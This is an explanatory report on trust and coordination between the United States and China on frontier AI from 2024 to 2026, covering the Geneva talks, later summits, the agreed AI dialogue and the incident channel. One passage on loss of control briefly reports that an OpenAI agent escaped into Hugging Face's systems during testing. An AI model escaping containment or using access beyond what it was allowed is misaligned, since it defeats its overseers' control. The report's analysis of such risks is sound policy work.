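# Trust and coordination between the United States and China on advanced AI since 2024

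## What counts as trust and coordination between two rival AI powers?

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models (frontier AI) and the agents that use them to carry out tasks on their own. Both governments treat AI as a contest for economic and military advantage, and both say that some of its dangers threaten everyone. Their officials first met to discuss those dangers in Geneva in May 2024, then held no official talks on the subject for more than two years. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Analysts have nonetheless said that the two countries have almost no trust and no working coordination mechanism. How accurate that judgement is depends a lot on what trust and coordination mean.

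### Why these two countries matter most

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models available to the public. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The Chinese firm Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire judged it to be the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese model of any kind.

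Two estimates put China close behind the United States in AI, though they use different measures and can't be compared directly. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Mozilla placed Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

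The gap in chips is wider. US export controls restrict the sale of AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related services to China. The best chip that Chinese buyers can license under these controls is the H200, from the second tier of the American designer Nvidia's range. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent has an interest in stressing the American lead, and Chinese state media in stressing how far it has shrunk.

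The close race matters for safety because neither government can contain the technology by regulating only its own companies. Under strict American rules, people could still download Chinese models of nearly the same ability, and no one can recall a model once its weights are public. Chinese rules would not restrict the American companies building the most advanced models. Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that neither country can fully address the risks alone.

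Of the four dangers that come up repeatedly, the two governments' interests overlap most plainly on misuse by non-state groups, since neither gains if terrorists or criminals get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Bessent said in May 2026 that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to such groups, according to Quartz (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on how each government handles AI, suggests that nuclear, biological and similar risks may be the easiest to address first, whereas American complaints about Chinese hacking make cyber risks particularly sensitive.

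Loss of control over agents is less familiar to diplomats but no longer hypothetical. Xiao Qian, who helps run a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes one case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). During testing, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it.

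The remaining two, accidents and military escalation, overlap. A faulty warning, a misclassified target or an unintended cyber operation may look like a deliberate attack, and Xiao points out that a government that already distrusts its rival may have little time or information to tell the difference. On this account, a technical failure in one country could start a crisis that neither wanted.

### Trust, coordination and a way to measure them

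Trust is the expectation that the other side will keep a commitment even when breaking it would benefit that side and might go undetected. A coordination mechanism is a standing arrangement, with named participants and procedures, that changes what either side does. Trust and coordination mechanisms can each exist without the other.

Drug enforcement is a case of coordination with little trust. In May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* described China as a source of the fentanyl and precursor chemicals reaching drug producers in North America. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that by September 2026 the two countries' police and narcotics agencies had worked jointly on several cases and arrested dozens of suspects. This coordination requires little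 trust because arrests are easy to confirm.

The end of the Cold War offers the reverse case. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar pledges eight days later. The two countries signed no treaty and sent no inspectors, although such weapons are small and easy to hide. Each had its own reasons to act, so this was not pure trust, but each accepted a promise it could not properly check. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its pledges.

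Verification means finding out whether the other side is keeping a commitment without relying on its word. The more verification an agreement includes, the less the two sides need to trust each other.

Coordination also comes in degrees. The table sets out five levels, each with an example from outside AI.

| Level | What the two sides do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Officials meet, or know whom to call | American and Chinese ambassadors met 136 times in Geneva and Warsaw between 1955 and 1970, while their governments had no diplomatic relations |
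| Common statements | Both governments put their names to the same words | Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| Notification of incidents | Each warns the other when something goes wrong | In 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other at once of any accident that risked a nuclear detonation and war |
| Shared tests or standards | Experts on both sides measure or build things the same way | American and Soviet engineers designed a common docking system for the Apollo–Soyuz space flight of 1975 |
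| Verified limits | Each restricts itself and lets the other check | Under a 1987 treaty the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, with inspectors from the other side watching |

Each level is more awkward for governments than the one before. A meeting takes only a little time. Notification obliges a government to admit a failure to its rival, possibly before it understands the failure itself. Shared tests reveal how good a country's methods are, and verified limits require giving the other side some access to the systems. Countries do not always reach the levels in order. For example, the 1971 promise on accidents came well before the 1985 statement. Agreements at a high level can also end, as when the United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

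Contact and joint statements can exist for years without changing anyone's behaviour, so they are not a coordination mechanism by themselves. A notification line is one if both governments have named the people at each end and those people use it.

### Official talks, unofficial dialogues and readouts

Official talks, or "track one", are meetings between government representatives acting in their official capacity. Unofficial dialogues, or "track two", bring together scholars, former officials or company staff who do not speak for their governments. If serving officials join them, diplomats call the dialogue "track 1.5". One example of track two is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where the Chinese computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao has signed statements on AI red lines alongside Western researchers. Participants in unofficial dialogues can suggest ideas that an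 official could not, but they cannot bind anyone. They also face political risk. Xiao writes that researchers need to be able to take part without worrying that it will make later travel or academic exchanges harder.

After an official meeting, each government usually publishes a readout, which is its own summary of the meeting. Readouts are the main public evidence for most US–China talks, and the two versions often differ. After the September 2026 summit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for all AI and does not mean AI that surpasses humans. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump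 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but it does not appear in the English text that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Differences between readouts can matter more when they concern what each side has promised to do than when they concern a name.

Much of what officials can realistically agree on at an early stage consists of confidence-building measures. These are modest steps, such as notification or an exchange of information, that lower the risk of misreading a rival without requiring either side to give up a capability. Xiao proposes starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building something more formal on them later. Outside AI, the two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a comparable measure, a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, as soon as possible.

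### Who speaks for each government

A senior director of the White House National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation to the 2024 AI talks in Geneva. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Asia Society notes that neither government put its arms-control officials in charge.

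By 2026 the Treasury had taken over the US lead on AI talks with China, which were conducted through trade negotiations. In May 2025 the United States had named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as its representatives for those negotiations, and China had named Vice Premier He Lifeng. The agenda later expanded to include AI. The same three men met in New York on 20 September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by China's state news agency published in China Daily, has a text that covers economic and trade consultations and devotes only its closing sentence to AI.

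Bessent has some claim to handle AI issues. The Treasury has worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix software flaws that new AI models could expose, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. More importantly, Bessent has the president's confidence. But the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and Bessent's staff is small. The Commerce Department, not the Treasury, licenses chip sales to China, and when reporters asked about approvals for the H200 in May 2026, Bessent said he knew nothing about them.

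The Commerce Department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. The leading American developers voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models, but it cannot block a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. Elsewhere in the government, the national cyber director in the White House handles cyber policy, a State Department bureau handles arms control, and the Energy Department runs classified tests of nuclear risk.

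China also splits the work among several bodies, though along different lines. The foreign ministry represents the country in international AI talks but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that govern AI at home. The commerce ministry has more leverage through export controls and trade tools, but higher-ranking bodies can overrule it in sensitive cases. He Lifeng outranks both ministries and runs trade negotiations with the United States, but other senior leaders oversee technology policy and the internet regulator that clears AI services for public use. According to Quartz, Beijing was still deciding in July 2026 which ministries to send to talks planned for September, and it wanted the discussions to be technical rather than political. But China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. Its nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a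 network of institutes and does not test models itself.

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who understand the models best have little power to commit their government, and those with the power cannot judge the models. It argues that this gap may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust. That is plausible for the upper levels of coordination, since shared tests need testers on both sides with permission to talk. The gap explains less about the lower levels, such as exchanging telephone numbers, which two governments can do without a model-testing agency.

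### The starting point in November 2023

Official contact between the United States and China on these dangers began at a multilateral meeting, the first global AI summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) traces the series of summits that began there. The two countries were among the 28 that signed the Bletchley Declaration, together with the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by intent or by accident, and resolved to work together on the risks. The declaration was broad and created no obligations specifically between Washington and Beijing.

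Two weeks later, on 15 November, President Joe Biden and Xi met at an estate in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The White House presented the talks as a way to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve safety. The Chinese government listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among several areas of cooperation, along with a working group on narcotics and the resumption of high-level military contacts. Neither government announced a date, an agenda or a lead agency for the AI talks, and they took six months to arrange the first meeting.

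## Why did the Geneva talks of May 2024 have no second round?

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, did much of the preparation for the talks. Sullivan told PBS in February 2026 that the two of them had drawn up the proposal, which their presidents then approved. After they met again in Bangkok in January 2024, a US official said the dialogue could start within a few months, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. In April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing to hold the first formal talks, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. An unofficial dialogue on AI in national security, which the Brookings Institution and a centre at Tsinghua University had run since 2019, also helped bring about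 the Geneva meeting, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

The two governments announced different agendas. The White House said that officials would discuss how each government understood the risks of advanced AI and sought to address them. A senior American official described the meeting as groundwork for later rounds, not an attempt to reach major deals, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Beijing's agenda was wider. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", and attributed the list to both sides. The last item left room for export controls, the subject that Beijing most wanted to raise, but American officials had told reporters that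 their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", as the South China Morning Post (2024) reported.

American officials also had a diplomatic motive. One of them told the same newspaper that other countries would find Washington more credible on AI safety if they saw it dealing seriously with China.

### Seven hours in a Geneva hotel

Delegations of about nine officials each met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

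Yang's delegation had officials from more agencies than the one led by Chhabra and Center. They came from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Both governments published the same list of participating bodies.

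*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who described a disappointing day. By their account, the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. A Japan Times report soon after the meeting was more positive, saying that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. The two accounts are compatible, because Chinese officials could take an accidental nuclear war seriously while regarding loss of control over AI as a remote problem.

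### Two accounts of one meeting

The two governments issued separate readouts. The White House published the American readout as *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and the newsletter Geopolitechs published a full English translation of the Chinese one.

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
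| Main subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance, and ways to use AI for economic and social development |
| Principles | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy so that all countries can benefit from it | AI should put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | Continue building a global consensus on safe AI; no mention of the United Nations | The United Nations should take the leading role in forming a global framework and standards |
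| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | A "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI |
| Common ground | None beyond the exchange of views | Both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, and reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed in "San Francisco", China's name for the Woodside meeting |
| What comes next | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication on AI risk | China was willing to strengthen communication with other countries, "including the United States" |

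Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The United States accused China of misusing AI, and China objected to export controls. The White House did not specify the misuse. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the White House probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, which would have made the accusation a complaint about Chinese government policy as much as about safety.

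The texts also differ on who made the commitments. In the American version, only the United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication. Only the Chinese version attributes statements to both sides, and those are very general. Neither gives a date for another meeting, although Beijing implied there would be more by calling this one the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue.

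### A second round "at an appropriate time"

According to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said shortly after the meeting that it would best be judged by whether the talks continued. The best opportunity to continue them came on 27 and 28 August 2024, when Sullivan visited Beijing to meet Wang.

The two governments again published different accounts of Wang and Sullivan's meeting. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only a discussion of "progress and next steps" on several Woodside commitments, including AI safety and risk,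 and does not mention a second round. News reports, such as Lim's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* (2024), also described an agreement to hold one.

The phrase "at an appropriate time" committed Beijing to very little. In the same sentence, the Chinese ministry announced a video call between regional military commanders, which the Americans expected "in the near future". The commanders spoke on 10 September, less than two weeks after Sullivan's visit, but the AI talks did not take place that autumn. Biden and Xi declared in Peru in November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not revive the Geneva talks before Biden left office on 20 January 2025.

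Sullivan has since told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang were convinced the two countries needed some form of cooperation and had authorised it, but that "their level of urgency was considerably lower than ours" and they expected a long process. This is only one side's account, and it describes slowness rather than refusal. The Chinese government itself had announced a second round in August.

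After the change of president in January 2025, the lack of a second round became at least partly an American choice. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

### Did the wrong people meet?

A common explanation is that the two delegations had different expertise and goals. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also describes a "mismatch" between the delegations and says it caused the discussion to drift into politics and trade.

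The published lists of participants complicate this account. The Chinese agencies included the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries, all of which work on AI, while Chhabra and Center held posts in national security and diplomacy. American officials had also ruled out using the meeting to promote technical collaboration, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, which limited what engineers could have done there. The mismatch probably lay in who ran the Chinese delegation and how much its members knew about frontier models, which a list of ministries does not show.

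The mismatch between the delegations explains a poor first round much better than it explains the absence of a second. If personnel had been the main problem, the obvious remedy would have been to ask for different people at the next meeting.

### Risk against access to technology

More fundamentally, the Americans wanted to talk about the dangers of the most advanced systems, while the Chinese wanted relief from restrictions on the chips needed to build them. Singer mentions a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Washington turned that down in 2024, and Singer thinks it should do so again. Without such a deal, Beijing could expect another meeting to achieve little on chips, its main concern.

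China was also suspicious of the subject that Washington cared about. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, has described the Chinese objection as a matter of equality, arguing in May 2026 that China would exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents but would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Cai's remarks appear in *China-US Launch AI Dialogue*, an article from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI.

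American officials disagree about how sincere the Chinese lack of interest was. Sullivan thinks it was mostly genuine. On this view, Chinese leaders cared more about spreading AI through their economy than about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, so warnings about losing control of AGI seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was either uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He notes that Chinese developers follow American AI closely and complain openly about their shortage of computing power. This shows that Chinese developers wanted to reach the frontier, but the evidence concerns engineers at companies and mostly dates from 2026, so it doesn't show that the officials in Geneva were pretending.

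### Chip rules and the American election

New American restrictions repeatedly gave Beijing reason to complain. On the day of the Geneva meeting, the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors, electric cars and other goods. It issued further technology controls in September and December 2024 and in January 2025. The September rules came about a week after Sullivan left Beijing, so they may have discouraged China from naming a date for a second round.

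The chip restrictions made another meeting less attractive to Beijing, but they were not enough on their own to stop the two governments from talking. Washington had imposed its main controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023, and Xi still approved the dialogue a month later. In August 2024 Wang told Sullivan to end the "suppression" of Chinese trade and technology, but at the same meeting he agreed in principle to a second round.

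The American election explains the end of the process better than it explains the delay. After Biden withdrew from the race in July 2024, Chinese officials had reason to wait for the result, since the American team would be replaced, or at least reshuffled, within six months. But Beijing still dealt with the departing administration when it saw a reason to. The military commanders held their call during the campaign, and Xi made the nuclear statement with Biden eleven days after Donald Trump had won. The election result mattered a great deal after January 2025, because the new administration did not want the talks.

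### Was the delay a form of leverage?

China has often suspended dialogues to punish the United States over unrelated disputes. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, gives the example of 2022, when Beijing halted several military, law enforcement and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Kimmel also reports a common view among American hawks that Beijing draws out negotiations because delay preserves the status quo.

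The lapse of the AI talks does not look like open retaliation by China. In July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry publicly suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It announced no such suspension of the AI talks, and six weeks later it agreed to a second round. It is harder to rule out that China quietly delayed as a bargaining tactic, since from outside this would look much the same as a lack of urgency. Washington continued to add controls, so if delay was a tactic, it did not work.

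Kimmel also points out that both governments may want to talk without doing anything, for instance to appear responsible or to add to a list of summit results. Credibility with other countries, which an American official mentioned before Geneva, is a benefit of this kind, and the United States could get most of it from a single meeting.

Most likely, the two sides' conflicting aims made a second round a low priority for Beijing in 2024, and the change of administration then removed the American officials who were pressing for one. The chip rules and the choice of delegates added to the strain but would probably not have ended the dialogue by themselves. Much of the evidence on Chinese motives comes from Americans, so a fuller Chinese account could change this conclusion.

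### What critics and participants said afterwards

From the start, critics called the meeting empty. Geopolitechs introduced its translation of the Chinese readout by saying there was "no agreement or material outcome". China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that the meeting produced no concrete decisions or joint statement, and that nobody had expected any. Singer wrote two years later that Geneva had "failed to deliver meaningful progress". Chinese state media criticized the Americans more than the meeting. The experts in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) described China as open to cooperation and said that American "hegemony" undermined it.

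Sullivan was more positive about the nuclear statement that followed in November 2024, telling the Los Angeles Times it was "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on ...". But MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither government made its nuclear policy conditional on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce what each already wanted. It is also unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the statement, since the State Department had been pressing China on the subject before the meeting.

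The Americans who worked on the talks have drawn different lessons from them. Sullivan told PBS that Trump and Xi should order similar talks in 2026. Remler advised the Trump administration to approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations" and American interests in mind. Center, who had led the delegation with Chhabra, expressed doubts about that September's summit in an interview, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026).

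### What Geneva did yield

The meeting showed that the two governments could discuss the dangers of AI for a full day in a dedicated forum, even while fighting over chips and tariffs. American officials learned that their Chinese counterparts would not treat loss of control over AI as urgent and would raise export controls whatever the agenda. They told the Chinese officials directly that the controls were not negotiable. Each government also learned which agencies the other would send.

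These gains amount to contact, the lowest level of coordination. The two sides issued no joint statement in Geneva and set up no procedure for reporting incidents. They also did not agree on a schedule of future meetings, which the next American administration would have had to either attend or cancel.

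## How did AI talks resume in 2025 and 2026, and what was agreed?

The two governments held no official talks on AI in 2025. They began the year with a tariff war, in which American duties on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent in April, and spent much of the rest negotiating a truce. Bessent and He Lifeng met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur between May and October. They mainly discussed tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl and the ownership of TikTok. AI came up mostly in discussions of which chips American companies could sell to China.

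The Trump administration also had little interest in diplomacy on AI safety. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI risks on his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance said at an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States declined to.

### Busan, October 2025

Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025 in Busan, South Korea, for the first time in Trump's second term. According to the Chinese readout, Xi named AI as one of several areas with good prospects for cooperation, alongside illegal immigration, telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, and said that the relevant departments should talk more. The White House's fact sheet, published two days later, covered rare earths, fentanyl, soybeans and tariffs but did not mention AI cooperation.

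In his remark, Xi did not propose a meeting or name a risk. Busan mattered for AI mainly because the trade truce calmed relations enough for the two leaders to plan several meetings in 2026. The truce also strengthened the position of the officials who had negotiated it, and AI later returned to the agenda through them rather than through the diplomats who had gone to Geneva in 2024.

### Beijing, May 2026

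American officials had a new reason to raise AI by the time Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026. In April, the American company Anthropic had limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. Only selected organisations could use it, to help secure their own systems. During the visit, Bessent, whose department has worked with banks on such flaws, said the two countries would work on a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups.

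A protocol of that kind would be hard to apply to China's leading companies. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview on servers it controlled, but many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Whatever Bessent and the Chinese officials discussed in Beijing, it did not stop Moonshot AI from releasing Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models, with open weights two months after the summit.

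Trump was vaguer than Bessent. On the flight home on 15 May, he told reporters, "We talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026). Asked what kind, he said the ones "that we talk about all the time". The Next Web (2026) noted that no signed text on AI emerged and judged his comments more a signal about process than a policy announcement. The White House's 17 May fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opened with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn.

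Chinese accounts of the same summit were more definite. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, says the two presidents "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI". A headline in the newsletter Geopolitechs also said that China had announced a new AI dialogue after the visit. If these accounts are right, the two governments had agreed to the dialogue in principle at least four months before they presented it as a new agreement in September. Trump's word "possibly" suggests that the American side regarded it as less settled.

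Specialists were cautious about how much the summit had changed. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind and expected later meetings to test commitments and limit risks but not resolve the main conflicts. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of experts on science and technology relations, described the promise of the newly announced channels as "uncertain". By contrast, an analysis from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said the meeting had given the subject a more pragmatic place in US-China relations.

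### From a plan in July to a meeting in New York

Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared it was losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. They also expected the United States to tighten its restrictions whatever happened in the talks.

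Beijing wanted technical discussions, but the trade negotiators Bessent, Greer and He led the meeting in New York on 20 September. China Daily described the consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive, much the same words Beijing had used about the Geneva talks.

Bessent said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. This was more specific than the American aim in Geneva, where officials had come to compare views on risk. Trade officials can also discuss notification more easily than model testing, because the two sides can agree to warn each other before they agree on how to measure a danger.

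### Why New York became the "first" AI dialogue

On 24 September, China's commerce ministry told a press conference that the New York talks were the two countries' first dialogue on AI. This seems inconsistent with the Chinese foreign ministry's description of the earlier Geneva talks as the "first meeting". A commentary from Fudan University also still counts Geneva as the first round.

"First" probably means the first under Trump. New York was also the first AI meeting in the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry speaks for those negotiations, whereas its foreign ministry had run the Chinese side in Geneva. When the two governments announced a named AI dialogue a few days later, both referred to its "next exchange", which implies that they counted New York as the first.

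Treating the talks as a new series suited both governments. The Trump administration did not have to present them as a continuation of Biden's policy, and Beijing did not have to explain what had happened to the second round it had announced in August 2024. But the new arrangement did not require officials to take up the questions their predecessors had left open in Geneva.

### Mixed signals before the September summit

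Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. In the same week, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, the heads of two leading American AI companies asked the UN Security Council for more international cooperation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then moving on to ways for governments to verify each other's commitments and a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg compares Bessent's mechanism with Amodei's request, although Bessent's covered only two countries and had no verification.

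On the morning of 24 September, Trump appeared to rule out anything new on AI. In a post quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and he claimed that China took the same position. He added that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice, which suggests that he saw prosecution under American law as sufficient.

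Xi described China's position differently a few hours later, standing beside Trump at the White House. He said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to manage AI for good and to keep its development under human control. This did not commit China to anything specific, but it is hard to reconcile with leaving everything as it is. Xi also had reason to sound cooperative, because China was presenting itself to other countries as the more responsible AI power and was asking Washington to loosen its chip controls.

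After the summit, Greer said that there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). This seems to contradict what the White House published late that night. Greer may have meant that the leaders had added nothing to the channel he had already worked out with Bessent and He in New York. Either way, his remark shows that one of the two American negotiators did not regard AI as a major result of the visit.

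### The September texts side by side

The White House published its results late on Friday 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's foreign ministry published a list of eight outcomes the next day. The two governments issued no joint document on AI, but their passages on it match almost clause for clause, so officials probably negotiated the wording. Both passages appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

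| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
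| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Both agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

The two governments agreed much more closely than in 2024, when each published its own complaint and only the Chinese readout claimed any common ground. This time neither side attached a complaint to the AI passage. Both gave a month for the next exchange, whereas in 2024 Beijing had offered only "an appropriate time".

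The American wording was "by" November and the Chinese was "in" November. The difference is small, but a session in October would have satisfied only the American wording. Xinhua used the Chinese wording in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which said the next round would take place in November. Under either text, a meeting should have happened before December.

Both governments left out most of the details the dialogue would need to work as an institution, including which agencies would lead it, what rank the participants would hold and how often they would meet. Stan (2026) calls it a "regular dialogue" in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but the published wording commits the two governments to only one further exchange. It also doesn't define an incident, and much of the channel's value depends on that definition.

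Neither AI passage took up the protocol on non-state groups that Bessent had suggested in May. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include it, along with almost anything else. The word "benefits" is useful to Beijing because it leaves room to raise access to technology, which it had pressed the Americans on in Geneva.

AI also ranked fairly low among the summit's results, coming seventh of eight in the list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It followed a paragraph on drug enforcement and preceded one on two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The trade paragraph ended with the two presidents giving instructions to carry out what their negotiators had agreed, but the AI paragraph contained no such instruction.

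The White House quickly set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue on super intelligence but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. A two-country channel is compatible with that position, but extending a US–China arrangement to other governments later would be harder.

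Analysts who spoke to CBS News saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, but they thought the agreed steps were important because they set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. For AI, that depended on the group meeting.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose when he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, a week before leaving for Shenzhen. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

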